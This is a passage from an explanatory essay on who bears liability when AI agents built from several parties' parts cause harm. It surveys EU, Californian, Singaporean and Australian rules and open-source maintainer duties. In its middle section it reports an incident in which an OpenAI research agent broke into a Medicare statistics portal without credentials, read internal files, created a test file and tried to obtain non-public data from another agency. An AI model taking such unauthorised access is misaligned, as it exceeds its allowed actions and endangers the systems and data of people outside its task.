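A check that costs each shop £1,000 a year isn't worth building to prevent a £200 loss, and no shop will sue over that amount. A £5,000 test by the author would prevent £100,000 of losses, but the author may never run it if the shops bear those losses.

This is the case for putting duties upstream, on the parties that have the information and can make repairs. Kolt proposes allocating liability by each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy harm afterwards. Access to safety test results and the power to alter the agent's design would be evidence of the ability to prevent harm. The proposal works well when one company has both the ability and the resources. In the refund case, though, the author could have prevented the error but may be a single programmer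 without savings, while the model provider could pay but could not have prevented it.

Upstream parties also can't foresee every use of what they make. A payments server that is safe enough for £40 refunds may be unsafe for house purchases, and its author may never learn that somebody is using it to buy houses. An author liable for every use might forbid most uses or raise the price for everyone. Kolt warns of a related danger if specialised agents are held to a higher standard than general ones. OpenAI or Google might then leave specialised agents to companies with less money to make them safe.

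A third group of proposals divides the burden, for example through a contract in which the author promises to compensate the shop for bugs. That works between large companies, but a small shop usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms, and common open-source licences such as MIT disclaim all liability.

Insurance would pay victims without a long dispute over fault. An insurer that covers many shops could also see their combined losses, which no single shop can, and press the author to fix the server. The weakness of insurance is that agents built on the same parts can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 500 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a £20,000 claim. It expects five claims a year, or £100,000. If the shops' failures are independent, the chance of more than 15 claims in a year is below one in 10,000. If all the failures come from one shared model, the expected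 cost is the same, but there is a 1% chance each year of 500 claims at once, costing £10 million.

Under joint liability, the victim can recover the whole loss from any responsible party, and the parties then divide the cost among themselves. The victim doesn't have to trace the failure to one agent or step, which is often impossible. But the cost falls on whichever company has the most money, even if its share of the fault is small, so it may stop supplying customers it considers careless.

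In cases like the refund, it makes sense to let the victim claim from the deployer and to give the deployer a realistic way to recover its loss from whoever supplied the faulty part. That recovery needs legal support because, judging by the arithmetic, shops with small losses won't pursue them one by one.

### The law in December 2026

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document their models and give companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations.

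The second set of duties covers high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a job or a loan. Their providers will have to manage risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

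The Act does cover systems built from several parties' components. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, services and components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A deployer that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. A lender that adapted the refund service to judge people's creditworthiness would therefore have to meet all the requirements.

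The kettle shop's service isn't high-risk, so none of this would apply to it even in the EU. People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are also exempt from the written agreements, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they are among the most powerful. The Act doesn't cover whole systems released under such licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules. An agent built largely from open-source parts could be high-risk even though most of its suppliers had no obligations to its provider.

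The AI Act mostly regulates conduct and leaves compensation to other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025. The main EU-wide law on compensation is now the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product. The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and the victim can claim the full amount from either.

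The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect was likely.

The Directive would still not cover the wrong refund. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses, and businesses can't claim. A customer might have a claim if an agent wiped their family photos, but the shop would have none if the agent emptied its account. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for defects in the software.

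California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the way of avoiding liability that Oliver described. The law creates no new liability, so the victim still has to prove their case, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to the fault of others. If the refund case arose in California, the shop couldn't blame its agents' autonomy, but it could still blame the author of the payments server.

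Singapore has chosen guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), issued by its media and technology regulator, IMDA. The framework states that organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. It describes the supply chain more directly than the other texts, naming model developers, system providers, tool providers, deployers and end users. Under the framework, deployers should settle in their contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. If a supplier's product lacks features such as logs of tool calls, they should look for an alternative or limit what the agent can access.

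IMDA also says that deployers should reconsider a deployment if the contracts leave gaps. This is good advice for a bank that can negotiate, but less useful to a shop whose supplier offers one set of terms. It also doesn't settle who pays when something goes wrong.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Systems built from several parties' parts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Model providers must inform companies that build on their models |
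| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Written agreements with suppliers, except most open-source ones |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Makers of the product and of the component are both liable |
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | No special rule, but defendants can point to others' fault |
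| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance since January 2026 | Deployers stay accountable and should settle duties by contract |

### The Medicare portal breach

In the Australian case, control was hardly divided. OpenAI supplied the model, ran the agent and set its task, so it was provider, deployer and user at once. The only other party was Services Australia, the agency that ran the website.

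The agent had been asked to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It found a way to make the server for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, carry out its instructions without an account or password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages, dates this to the early morning of 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The agent read parts of internal program files, listed others and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

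| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
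| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review | 144 |

At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He now thought it better to inform people early, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged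 to parliament that notification was at their own discretion. The Australian public learned of the breach because the company responsible chose to report it.

The government's handling also had faults. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after OpenAI's email. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. The portal had already been offline for three days, so secrecy was no longer needed to keep attackers from using the flaw.

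Early public statements may also have understated what happened. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, described the agent's contact with three other government sites as apparently "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

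The review recommends stricter reporting, but accounts differ on how firm the commitment is. Reuters reports that Australia will require AI companies to report breaches, but the third recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and set up a regulator that can test models and impose significant penalties. The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings.

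A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, and the news then stayed within the government for nine days. A deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach would shorten the 29 days, but shortening the 54 requires better monitoring. OpenAI found this breach only when it reviewed old runs after the attack on Hugging Face. A strict deadline could discourage such reviews, because companies would have to report only the breaches they find. The government appears to have seen this problem. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties.

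HeadTopics also reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences and says the agent broke no current law. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the claim that the agent broke no law has not been tested in court.

The government will now consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Ordinary hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the breach. Under a "failure to prevent" offence, liability would depend instead on whether the company took adequate steps to prevent it. Britain has used the same approach to corporate bribery since 2011, and companies can defend themselves by showing they had adequate procedures.

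Such an offence would be simple to apply to OpenAI in this case. For an agent assembled like the refund service, the law would also have to specify whose failure counts. A law that covered only the deployer could expose a shop to prosecution for a flaw in a model it can't inspect, while one that covered every contributor would include the volunteers whose code the agent uses.

### Duties for volunteer maintainers

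There is a reasonable case for giving maintainers some duties, because one correction to a popular framework or server can protect thousands of systems. Some public MCP servers have no instructions for reporting a security flaw privately, and adding them takes a few minutes.

Heavier duties are harder to justify for volunteers, who earn nothing from the software and have little control over how people use it. Their easiest response to a legal risk is to stop work. The code would remain available under its licence, but nobody would fix it, so a rule meant to improve safety could leave users with more unrepaired software.

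The closest test is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. When the Commission proposed it in 2022, open-source organisations objected that it could make unpaid developers responsible for products built by others. The Python Software Foundation, which supports the programming language most agent frameworks use, warned that it might be liable for code it gives away. Lawmakers changed the text, and the final version, from 2024, exempts open-source software that its developers don't supply commercially.

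The Act also creates a lighter category for "stewards", organisations such as foundations that provide lasting support for open-source software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but can't be fined under the Act. Manufacturers have most of the duties. They must check the outside components they use and, if they find a flaw in one, tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written.

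This division suits agent frameworks fairly well. The shop's integrator would have to examine the payments server before selling the refund service, and report the bug to the volunteer who wrote the server. The volunteer would get help along with the report.

The exception for volunteers is also narrower than it seems, because companies back most of the leading frameworks, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and LangChain. Whether a free library counts as commercial when its owner earns money from related services will depend on the details, and LangChain, which sells monitoring tools for agents, is a likely test case. Companies also publish the public MCP servers that account for most downloads, so duties limited to companies would still cover much of what people install.

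Moving abroad would not help a developer much, because EU product rules depend on where a product is sold, not where its author lives. A volunteer is more likely to give up the project, publish it anonymously or tell Europeans not to use it. The warnings about such withdrawals were made while the law was being drafted, and neither they nor the hope that the law will make software safer has been tested yet.

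The attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, shows how little some volunteers could do to meet a new legal duty. In 2024, an engineer discovered a back door in the software. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of its overworked maintainer and had gained the right to publish new versions. A rule requiring careful review would have fallen on that same maintainer, while a second, paid maintainer would have had a better chance of noticing the attack.

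The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Before then, researchers could record how quickly agent frameworks and servers fix reported flaws and how many maintainers they have. Once the duties begin, researchers could compare the commercial projects with the exempt ones.
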